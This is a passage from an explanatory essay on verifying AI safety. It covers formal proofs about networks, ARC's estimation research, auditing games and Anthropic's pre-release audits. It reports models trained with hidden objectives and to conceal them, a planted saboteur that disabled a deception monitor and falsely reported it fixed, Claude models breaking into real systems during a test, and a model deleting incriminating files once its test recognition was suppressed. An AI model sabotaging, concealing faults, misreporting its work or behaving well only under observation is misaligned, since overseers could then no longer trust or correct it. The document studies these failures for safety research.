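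In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reported 16 bugs in three systems that spread work over several computers and whose developers had proved their central parts correct. Some of the bugs were serious enough to crash a server or give users wrong results. Eleven were in the code that connected the proved part to the rest of the computer, three were in the specifications, and two were in the tools that checked the proofs. The proofs assumed that all of these were correct. The researchers found no errors in the protocols that had been proved correct.

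The errors in specifications matter most for AI. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of names and specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, so they also have to require that the output contain exactly the same names as the input. This omission is easy to notice and correct, but a large system can satisfy its specification and still do something nobody wanted because the author left out an obvious requirement. Butler and Finelli write that software is correct or incorrect "with respect to its specification". Konrad and colleagues make the same point about AI, that a formal check is decisive only within the system that people have specified.

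A computer can check a proof that a program is correct, but somebody still has to decide what "correct" means. For an AI model, deciding this may take most of the effort.

### Does the comparison carry over to networks?

Software is in several ways easier to inspect than a neural network, so the flaws that people miss in source code should worry those who want to read networks. Programmers usually know what a program is for. They divide it into modules, with rules about what each may do to the others, and a confused reader can sometimes ask the author. Even so, a missing check remained in OpenSSL for two years and a flaw remained in OpenBSD for 27. A translated network would have no author to ask. Researchers would have to identify any modules themselves, and they might miss connections between them.

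The flaws in OpenSSL and OpenBSD were apparently mistakes that nobody had tried to hide. Inspecting a network that had learned to deceive its inspectors would be more like reviewing the work of a dishonest programmer, who can make harmful code look innocent. That task is probably harder than the record of accidental bugs suggests.

In other ways, networks are easier to work with. Researchers can run a network on the same conversation a thousand times, change one activation each time, and record every number. They can do much of this with ordinary software too, but not with a human brain. Networks are also unusually easy to modify. Changing one instruction at random often breaks a program, but a network usually still works after small changes to its weights, and developers can train it towards different behaviour without knowing how it works. This helps with repair, but it doesn't make the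 network easier to understand, and a developer who changes a system without understanding it may not know what else has changed. For example, after researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it sometimes also output Rome as Barack Obama's birthplace.

Readable code would help most with fixing faults and checking the fixes. The programmers who fixed Heartbleed knew which lines to change, and anyone could check that the new lines did what they were supposed to do. Dai described giving a network feedback on its reasoning as "programming by nudging". If the network were faithfully translated into code, developers could edit the code directly and see what the edit affected. Mehta's discovery and the proof of seL4 both depended on being able to read the source. The history of software therefore supports Olah's belief that making networks readable would be worth a great deal of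 effort, but it gives no reason to think that reading them would be enough.

The record also depends on failures being survivable. Heartbleed was expensive, and attackers used it to steal data on an estimated 4.5 million patients from one American hospital company, but people repaired the flaw and carried on. Most software became dependable through many such rounds of failure and repair. If AI failures are similar, readable code could make each repair faster and more reliable, which is roughly what Shah expected in 2019 from ordinary engineering. If a single failure could be irreversible, the better example is seL4, where people wrote down what the system must do and proved that it does so.

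To judge whether code is correct, its readers need a specification. Heartbleed broke a rule that can be stated exactly: a program must never send back more data than it received. Researchers can state some properties of a neural network just as exactly and prove them from its weights, but nobody has yet written an equally precise rule against deceiving people.

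## Whether good behaviour can be proved from a model's weights

One prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, uses small neural networks to choose its advice. Engineers can write exact rules for these networks, such as never advising a sharp turn when the other aircraft is far away and moving off. Testers can try only some of the possible distances, angles and speeds. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a program that can check whether a rule holds for all of them.

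### Checking every input at once

The program works on networks made of ReLU units. Each unit calculates a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(0, z)$, so it is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs $z$. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly check whether any allowed input produces that pattern and breaks the rule. If no such input exists for any pattern, the rule holds for every allowed input, including those nobody thought to test.

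A network with 300 units has $2^{300}$ patterns, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros, which is too many to check one by one. Reluplex is designed to avoid doing so. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, it first solves the linear part while allowing some units' outputs not to match their inputs, and then corrects the mismatches. It splits a unit into an "on" case and an "off" case only when it has to, and often it doesn't have to. Katz and colleagues could analyse networks ten times larger than earlier tools could, though these were still tiny compared with a language model.

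### What the famous limits rule out

Katz and colleagues also proved that checking ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone who has an input that breaks the rule can confirm this quickly by running the network on it. But nobody knows a method that always finds such an input quickly when there is one. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, because it would also quickly solve thousands of other problems that seem hard.

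Even for ordinary software, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what the program does rather than how it is written, and some programs have it while others don't. This is Rice's theorem, from 1953. For example, if a checker could always tell whether a program will ever print the word "attack", it could also tell whether any program $Q$ that prints nothing eventually finishes. We could give the checker a new program that runs $Q$ and then prints "attack", which prints the word exactly when $Q$ finishes. But Alan Turing had already proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it finishes.

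Rice's theorem mostly doesn't apply to today's language models. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, points out that the theorem applies only to systems that can carry out any computation, whereas a deployed model has a fixed context window and limited numerical precision. A fixed window allows only a finite number of inputs, so in principle someone could try them all. In practice there are far too many, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{5000}$ different prompts of 1,000 tokens.

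Both results are about a single method that has to work for every possible system, so neither rules out proving that a particular system is safe. Rice's theorem covers operating systems too, yet people still proved seL4 correct. Developers could also train a network to be easy to verify, or refuse to release one when the checker can't reach an answer. This might reduce performance, but the theorems don't determine by how much.

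### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal argues that the limits are more serious than this, and that nobody can certify an AI system as aligned over an unlimited range of inputs. A perfect method of certification would need three properties:

- **Soundness:** it never certifies a misaligned system.
- **Completeness:** it certifies every aligned system.
- **Tractability:** its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

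According to Agarwal, a method can have any two of soundness, completeness and tractability, but never all three. One theorem is that a sound and complete method cannot be tractable, which follows from results by Katz and colleagues and by Rice. A second is that a sound and tractable method cannot be complete, because it can examine only finitely many inputs.

The paper illustrates both with a system that has a single weight, $\theta$. It takes a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and computes

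$$f_\theta(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, which means $\theta$ is at most 0.05. Then a system with $\theta = 0.04$ is aligned and one with $\theta = 0.06$ is not, but their outputs differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A tester who tries no input in that gap gets the same outputs from both. To be sound, the tester must certify neither, and so rejects the aligned system.

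However, anyone who can see the weight can compare it with 0.05. That check is sound, complete and nearly as fast as possible. Agarwal's definition allows a verification procedure to take the whole system as input, but the proof of the second theorem assumes that the procedure uses only the system's outputs on inputs it has tried. The second theorem therefore limits behavioural testing but does not apply to someone who reads the weights.

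The example is weaker than it looks even as a limit on testing, because a tester who knows the standard can try $x = 0.05$, where the aligned system outputs 1 and the misaligned one outputs 0. Agarwal's more exact version of the result avoids this problem by choosing the standard after the tester has chosen the inputs. The conclusion about testing is still right for complicated models, since a sleeper agent and a harmless copy of it would do equally well on every test that leaves out the trigger.

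The trilemma still holds, because the first theorem is enough to support it. If NP-complete problems have no fast solution, as is generally believed, then no fast method can be both sound and complete for all ReLU networks and all the rules that Reluplex can handle. But Agarwal goes too far in extending this to *any* non-trivial alignment property. For example, whether a ReLU network gives a positive output on one particular input is a non-trivial property, and running the network once settles it.

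Agarwal also reports an experiment on a network with 32 hidden units that should output at least 0.5 whenever its two inputs are both between 0.5 and 1. A method called interval bound propagation could certify this for a box covering 49% of that region, but not for one covering 64%. For the whole region, it could guarantee only that the output was at least 0.0002.

Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the second theorem, but the method, interval bound propagation, doesn't sample any inputs. It uses the weights to calculate the range of values each unit can take, layer by layer, and it fails because the ranges become too wide. Suppose two units both output the same number $x$, somewhere between 0.5 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other and adds 0.6. The result is always 0.6. But interval bound propagation doesn't track that the two units are equal, so it gives a range from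 0.1 to 1.1 and cannot certify that the output is at least 0.5. A method that tracked the equality could certify this.

The paper is more useful as advice on how to report safety evidence. Agarwal wants anyone who makes a safety claim to state which of the three properties they have given up and what the remaining guarantee does and doesn't cover. Certifying 49% of a region, for example, still provides a guarantee for that part.

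### Turning an explanation into a proof

The example of the two equal units also suggests how interpretability could help. Someone who understands how the parts of a network are connected can rule out combinations that a cruder method has to allow for. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on 151 very small transformers that had each learned to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

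There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences of four such numbers. The simplest proof is to run a model on all of them and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%, but it involves no understanding of the model, and the computation required grows very quickly with longer sequences or a larger vocabulary.

The researchers then worked out how the models do the task. A model attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. In the sequence 12, 40, 7, 38, the 40 gets about 12 times as much attention as the 38, so the model mostly copies the 40.

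One proof relies on the model blending information from the four positions. It checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the example above, it would check sequences such as 12, 40, 12, 38 and 7, 40, 7, 38. Gross and colleagues proved that if a model of this design is right on all the simplified versions of a sequence, it is also right on the original, because a blend of the 12 and the 7 cannot cause a larger error than the worse of the two. This reduces the number of cases from $64^4$ to something closer to $64^3$.

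An even shorter proof also uses the attention pattern. It groups all the numbers well below the largest and assumes the model is given the worst of them.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
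| The same, without one mathematical refinement | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The models' real accuracy is the same in every row, but the amount the proof can guarantee changes.

Proofs give researchers a demanding test of an explanation. Even a plausible explanation won't produce a short proof with a good bound unless it matches what the model computes. Gross and colleagues found that proofs treating the attention pattern as depending only on a number's size gave better guarantees for models in which this was closer to the truth.

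Such guarantees cover average accuracy, which may not be enough for safety. A model that is right 99.92% of the time still gets about 13,000 of the 16.8 million sequences wrong. If a model might do something catastrophic, people would want to know what it does in those cases. The method can use scores other than accuracy, but someone would have to define one for harm.

The main technical obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. Their explanation covers the large, regular parts of the weights and leaves many small irregularities unexplained. In practice these mostly cancel out. Suppose 100 irregularities each move the result up or down by 1. If they are unrelated, their total effect is usually around 10, but a proof has to allow for all 100 moving the result in the same direction. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, the worst-case error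 was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel.

Later work has extended what the proofs cover. Earlier accounts of the clock-arithmetic network described one layer only by listing its output for every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains that layer as a form of numerical integration. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned competing explanations of a more general kind of network into proofs. It argues that the earlier explanations were incomplete, and its own explanation gave better guarantees from shorter proofs. For image models, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) automates the search for circuits with provable guarantees that hold over whole regions of inputs.

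People had to write these early compact proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to build them automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that finds features across many layers at once. If $\varepsilon_\ell$ is the largest possible gap between the model and its explanation at layer $\ell$, then

$$\varepsilon_\ell \le K_\ell\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1} + \delta_\ell$$

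where $\delta_\ell$ is the new error at that layer and $K_\ell$ is the most that the layer can magnify an existing error. If each layer could double an error, 50 layers could multiply it by about a quadrillion. The researchers could get meaningful guarantees for single layers of a model that writes simple stories, but not for the whole model, which has only 33 million weights.

Part of the new error comes from features that affect the same neuron at the same time. The researchers retrained the crosscoder to make one feature dominate at each neuron. When they kept only that feature, the layer retained about 60% of its performance, compared with 10% with an ordinary crosscoder. Even with this improvement, the method is far from producing a proof about GPT-6.

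### Estimating behaviour without a proof

Gross and colleagues suggested that researchers might make more progress by studying what errors typically do instead of what they could do in the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has taken this approach. It wants to analyse a model's structure to estimate how often the model will do something catastrophic, without having to see it happen first.

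The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple case. Suppose that an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold together with probability

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}$$

Finding this out by testing whole outputs would take about $10^{18}$ tests. Estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million.

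The answer is correct only if the conditions are independent. If the same unusual prompt triggers all three, the true probability could be one in a million, a trillion times higher. A proof would have to rule this out, whereas ARC's estimate assumes independence until someone points out a connection. ARC's researchers believe that whenever such an assumption is badly wrong, there is a structural reason that a better explanation would include.

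ARC's central conjecture is that estimates of this kind can always do at least as well as random testing. Suppose testers run a model $M$ on $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs $x$ and average the results. For the same amount of computation, ARC wants an estimate $G$ whose error satisfies

$$\left(G - \mathbb{E}[M(x)]\right)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}[M(x)]$$

The right-hand side is the squared error the testers should expect. The full conjecture requires this on average over many different questions about the model, because an explanation for a single question could just contain the answer.

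The estimate also has to come from the model's structure. Suppose a model outputs 1 on all 100 random inputs in a test. A tester would infer that it nearly always outputs 1. Under ARC's method, those results would count only for the 100 inputs tested, and any conclusion about other inputs would need an explanation that covered them. This rule is strict, but it makes sense if the model might behave well only on inputs that look like tests.

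The explanations do not have to make sense to people, because an algorithm would use them to calculate the estimate. They could be as large and unreadable as the network itself. This avoids the objection that nobody could understand a full account of a large model, but it also gives up on understanding AI in the ordinary sense, and people would have to trust the algorithm's answer.

In 2025, ARC reported methods that matched sampling on some mathematical problems with random ingredients. Its method for random neural networks with several layers competed with sampling in experiments but did not yet have a full proof. In the finished paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues estimated the average output of simple ReLU networks without running them on any inputs. They started with a mathematical description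 of the inputs, including their averages and how they vary together, and calculated how each layer changes it. Keeping more detailed statistics makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The results for rare events matter more for safety. With about as much arithmetic as 5,695 random tests, the method could estimate the probability of events as rare as one in 570,000 with an error below 30%. That many random tests would usually find no such event.

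These results are impressive, but the networks were untrained, with random weights. The method also gets worse with depth, and with eight hidden layers its most detailed version did worse than sampling. Training creates the kind of structure that the calculation leaves out, so the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes the result as part of the "base case" and predicts that trained networks will be much more difficult.

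There is a little evidence from trained models. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton reported that methods using the internals of small transformers beat naive sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs. But ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, shows how hard it is to fully understand even very small models. It contains trained models with 8 to 1,408 weights, including some that find the second-largest number in a list.

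ARC's researchers could almost perfectly explain a model with 10 weights that compares two numbers. They calculated its error rate, about 1 in 13,000, from the weights alone. They think they more or less understand a model with 32 weights. They failed to explain one with 432 weights, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers. They worked out what several of its neurons do, but couldn't turn this into an estimate of its accuracy as good as one from sampling. They would consider producing such an estimate "a major research breakthrough".

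In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The director thinks good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but sees less than a 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than training the networks. One reason for pursuing the work anyway is that, if it is going to fail, ARC may find out within 6 to 12 months.

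Cryptographers have also shown, under standard assumptions, that someone could plant behaviour in a model that nobody could feasibly find afterwards, even with all the weights. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes, in response, building the explanation while the model is training. This might work for a developer who controls the training, but not for someone who downloads a finished model from a stranger.

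Even if ARC could handle trained networks, it would still need the distribution of the model's inputs and a mathematical function that scores how good or bad an output is. The estimates so far are for inputs with a known mathematical distribution, and nobody can write down the distribution of things people ask a chatbot. ARC has started to work out how to estimate it from examples. *A Mike's-Eye View* calls the scoring function the most neglected part of ARC's plans.

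### Proofs about the world

Whether a model's output is catastrophic depends on its effects. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others propose a guarantee that covers those effects. Their approach combines a *world model*, which describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification*, which describes what must and must not happen, and a *verifier*, which produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee could be a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

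Suppose an AI controls the gates of a dam. The world model would describe how rain, inflow and the gates affect the water level. The specification might be that the level never goes above a set line, and the verifier would have to show that no decision by the AI could break this rule in any weather the world model allows. The world model need not be complete. It can leave out things that don't affect the water level, such as fish, and it can allow for more rain than anyone expects.

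In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson doubts that formal verification will work for powerful AI. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules on which to base proofs. Even with such rules, a verifier would need accurate data about the present state of the world, which would be very hard to collect. Dickson finds it puzzling that leading advocates of verification have mostly dismissed these problems, since engineers have known about them for decades.

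Steve Omohundro, who also worked on the 2024 proposal, replied to the essay, agreeing with most of Dickson's specific points but not with the conclusion. He expected people to face much more powerful adversaries over the next decade, and AI systems to become much better at mathematics. He was right about the mathematics, but that improvement mainly makes it easier for the verifier to prove things about a world model. It does much less to show that the world model is correct.

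A cautious world model can deal with some of Dickson's objections. The dam engineer can allow for enough rain without predicting how much will fall. Such caution is much harder for an AI that talks to people. If the specification forbids manipulating them, the world model has to describe how a conversation changes what they believe and do, and allowing for every possible reaction would probably mean forbidding the AI to speak.

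Max Tegmark, another contributor to the proposal, has suggested proving things about a program extracted from a network. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which a network learned to add. An automated tool analysed the network and produced a Python program that did the same thing, and the researchers then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those not in the training data. The proof is about the Python program, so people would have to run that program instead of the network to benefit from it. That is an easy choice for addition, but for a language model, someone would first have to achieve the full translation that Olah hoped for.

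Tegmark also thinks that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, much as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. But drug companies get their bounds from clinical trials, which are closer to behavioural testing than to proof. Requiring proofs for AI would currently amount to a ban, while allowing statistical bounds like those for drugs would bring all the problems of testing a model that can recognise a test.

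In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that one proposal involving biology would need roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds is more in favour of using AI to write formally verified software, but does not think this can replace work on AI safety, partly because developers who built only such software would lose out to those who built general-purpose AI. Verified software would remove flaws that a hostile AI could exploit, but it would not stop the AI from persuading a person with legitimate access to do the damage.

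## What inspecting internals has found and fixed in real models

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model is free of dangerous faults, so developers search for them. They can measure how well a search works by playing auditing games, in which one side plants a fault in a model and the other tries to find it. Olah's team played these games with image networks. Since 2025, researchers have played them with language models, and developers have used some of the same tools on models they were about to release.

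### A hidden objective

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They gave a language model the objective of *reward hacking*, which means producing whatever scores well in training, whether or not people want it. They did this using documents that describe the behaviour, and also trained the model to conceal its objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), whose *AuditBench* builds on this work, report that three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective.

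It is hard to tell from four teams which tools made the difference, because auditors vary in skill and nobody can play the same game again after learning the answer. An AI agent can start afresh as often as researchers like, so Anthropic built one to play the game. It could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools. In one run described in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the agent used the interpretability tools to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. The agent still had to work out what objective would explain this habit.

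A single agent won the game 13% of the time. Agents tended to stick too closely to their early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so its success rate on a new model might be lower.

Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were both key to winning the game. This is good evidence that inspecting internals helped, but it doesn't show what inspection could achieve alone. The training data was unusually revealing because it included documents that described the fault. There may be no such documents for a fault that arises by accident, and outside auditors often cannot see a company's training data.

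### Internal tools against behavioural ones

Sheshadri and colleagues compared the tools on many more models. They trained versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flattered every user, another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

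The researchers made four models for each behaviour, 56 in all. Two learned the behaviour from 40,000 documents describing it, and the other two from conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained every model not to confess to its behaviour. They trained some only on examples of keeping the secret, and others also on examples of confessing, marked as bad. The models trained on both kinds of example confessed less.

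The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. After each investigation, it made ten guesses and won if any was right. It won 35.5% of the time using only ordinary chat.

The best tools were behavioural. The most successful raised the success rate to 58.0% by having a helper model write many different openings, which the target model continued as plain text, outside the usual conversation format. Having the target write what a *user* might say next gave 53.2%, and supplying the first words of its answers gave 51.6%. Without the helper, the agent did no better with these three techniques than with chat alone, so most of the benefit came from trying a wide variety of inputs.

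The researchers also tried five tools that use the model's internals. These were a sparse autoencoder, two kinds of steering, a method called the *logit lens* that reads activations from the middle of the model as if they were about to become output, and an *activation oracle*. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary words, so an auditor can ask what the model is representing at a particular token. On average, the internal tools changed the agent's success rate like this:

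| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to hide it | Effect of internal tools compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Good examples only | 6.7 points better |
| Documents | Good and bad examples | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | Good examples only | Within 1 point |
| Conversations | Good and bad examples | 3.8 points worse |

The tools performed very differently. Activation oracles and one kind of steering were the most useful, and each beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The other kind of steering, meant to make the model more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often claimed faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. In the group where internal tools helped, the four tools other than honesty steering found the behaviour in about 51% of runs on average, compared with 40.2% for chat and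 86.6% for the best behavioural tool.

One of the hidden behaviours was scepticism about AI regulation. In the version that was easiest to audit, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. The autoencoder showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about particular laws. Inspection is meant to produce leads like this, but two behavioural tools succeeded in 15 runs. The researchers had also used this model while tuning their tools, so all of these results may be inflated.

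In another case, the agent had the right evidence but did not use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". It explains why researchers can report that a tool produces informative output even though auditors do no better with it.

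As the researchers suggest, a more capable agent might do more with the same evidence, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026. Internal tools have done better in other studies. In a different auditing game, behavioural access alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. In another study, an agent that compared a model's activations before and after extra training identified the subject of that training significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

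That method needs a copy of the model from before the fault appeared, which a developer usually has. It may also work best on planted faults. Training a model on a narrow subject changes a small and fairly readable part of its activations, so Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than models whose faults arose from broader training.

### What behavioural audits catch

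Anthropic has also tested the audits it performs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, but did not train them to hide the sabotage from auditors. When asked to repair a program that monitored AI outputs for deception, one version made it stop checking for deception and reported that it was fixed.

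An automated agent tested these three models and two harmless ones, producing about 2,100 transcripts for each audit. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, read its reports and some of the transcripts. He correctly identified all five models within two hours. He was more than 97% confident about each saboteur, and thought it less than 50% likely that either harmless model was one.

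The automated agent by itself exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recognised the sabotage in individual transcripts of the other two, some of which even included the models stating their intentions. But the agent left this evidence out when it summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which contained other odd behaviour. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The same problem would remain with perfect tools for reading activations, because somebody would still have to notice the few alarming results among millions of ordinary ones.

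This audit used no internals, and it worked on models that made little effort to avoid detection. Treutlein and colleagues say future tests should include subtler sabotage and models that recognise an audit. People most want inspection for these cases, but the game does not show whether inspection would handle them.

Searching through behaviour also revealed the real incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. A fourth was in a set of transcripts that this search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search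 to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a simple scan had picked out, and the company found no other incident as serious.

These incidents left clear traces in the transcripts and could be discovered without reading activations, though it was hard to know where to look. Internals might help more in determining whether the models believed they were still in a simulation. If they did, the remedy is mainly better test environments, but if they had realised that the systems were real and carried on, the fault is much more worrying.

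### When models recognise a test

The same uncertainty affects ordinary safety tests, since a model may behave well only because it has recognised the test. Anthropic addressed this question with a steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, described in the model's *system card*, the report that accompanies a release.

One set of tests consisted of 100 scenarios that tempted a model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of them. Its successor, Sonnet 4.5, misbehaved in none, but in more than 80% it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

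Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes how researchers looked for the cause. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle of the model and compared the model early in post-training with the finished version. Some of the features whose activation had grown most on the test scenarios represented fake or suspicious content, fiction, and machine-written text. The model seemed to have become better at recognising artificial situations, even before it wrote anything.

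To find out whether this affected the model's behaviour, the researchers steered it away from 14 directions in its activations, one at a time. Ten were features from the autoencoder, and four came from comparing pairs of prompts. Suppressing any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. In one example, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files, but when the researchers suppressed a direction for testing, it did its routine work and then deleted them.

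These directions may also have carried other concepts, as the Google DeepMind team worried, but the researchers did test a simpler explanation, that steering might make any model behave worse by damaging its reasoning. They suppressed ten randomly chosen features at the same strength as the other features, and none of these suppressions caused any misbehaviour.

The 8–9% is the highest of 14 results, most of which were between 0% and 5%, and the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. The original result of 0% is also less certain than it looks, since seeing no failures in 100 tests is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. The experiment is fairly convincing evidence that recognising tests made some difference, but it is a poor guide to how often the model would misbehave in real use.

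The effect also varied by type of test. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the model mentioned a test every time, and suppressing the directions raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. In scenarios about financial crime, the model mentioned a test only 10% of the time and never misbehaved, even with the directions suppressed. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 really was better behaved than earlier models, and that recognising tests explained only part of the improvement.

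The model was not necessarily deceiving researchers. Anthropic points out that recognising a test might remind a model of its ethical principles, much as a speed camera may remind a driver of the limit. But a model that needs the reminder may still behave worse without it.

This is the best example so far of inspection contributing to a decision about a real model. Nobody had planted the fault, and behavioural tests could not easily have measured it, because testers would have needed scenarios that the model didn't recognise as tests. But the first clue came from the model's behaviour, as it kept writing that it was in a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, also could not rule out that the model's deception rates were low partly because it recognised tests.

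Anthropic recommended making inspection a standard part of testing before release, and continued to use it. Another Claude system card lists a similar experiment with suppressed directions. It also lists an investigation in which researchers monitored a model's features to study cases where it had left out concerning information. Here too, researchers used inspection to follow up on something they had seen in the model's behaviour.

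Models' ability to recognise tests has become more of a problem. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because it did not trust them to represent real behaviour, according to the system card quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. By June 2026, Anthropic had reported in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations seemed to largely distinguish tests from real use, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, and that Anthropic said this made its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

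In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that, in 96% of cases, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. A model can consider this possibility without believing it. If the model considered it equally often in real use, it would not be distinguishing real use from tests, and its good behaviour in tests might carry over. The finding about Sonnet 5 is more worrying in this respect because it concerns the difference between tests and real use.

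A high rate also makes the steering experiment harder to interpret. Researchers used it to estimate what Sonnet 4.5 would do if it didn't recognise a test. If a model suspects a test nearly all the time, few natural cases remain for checking the estimate. Anthropic already had this problem with Sonnet 4.5. The finished model produced too few responses that did not mention a test, so Anthropic had to use an earlier version to check whether its features predicted misbehaviour without steering. In 1,000 responses from the earlier version, the features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance.

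### METR's review

Anthropic uses evidence of this kind to argue that its models are safe enough to use. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in its models, which is close to claiming that no serious fault remains.

Anthropic supports this claim with four arguments. Two draw on experience with its earlier models and with training processes that researchers deliberately designed to produce bad behaviour. The third concerns how Anthropic trained the models in question, and the fourth relies on its tests of their alignment. Inspecting the models' internals could provide only part of the evidence for the fourth. Anthropic also acknowledges in the report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

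METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, as Anthropic had concluded. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

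They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR describes its review as fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report and did not test the models themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A company with a veto is more likely to soften a review than to make it harsher, so the criticism deserves to be taken seriously.

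If METR is right, the case for safety depends on models' limited capabilities, so it weakens as models improve, even if their alignment stays the same. Once models gain the capabilities they lack, the argument no longer holds. Evidence about what a model is trying to do could replace that argument, and interpretability is one of the few possible sources of such evidence. METR's judgement implies that the evidence was not yet strong enough to do so in the autumn of 2026.

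### Can the same tools repair a model?
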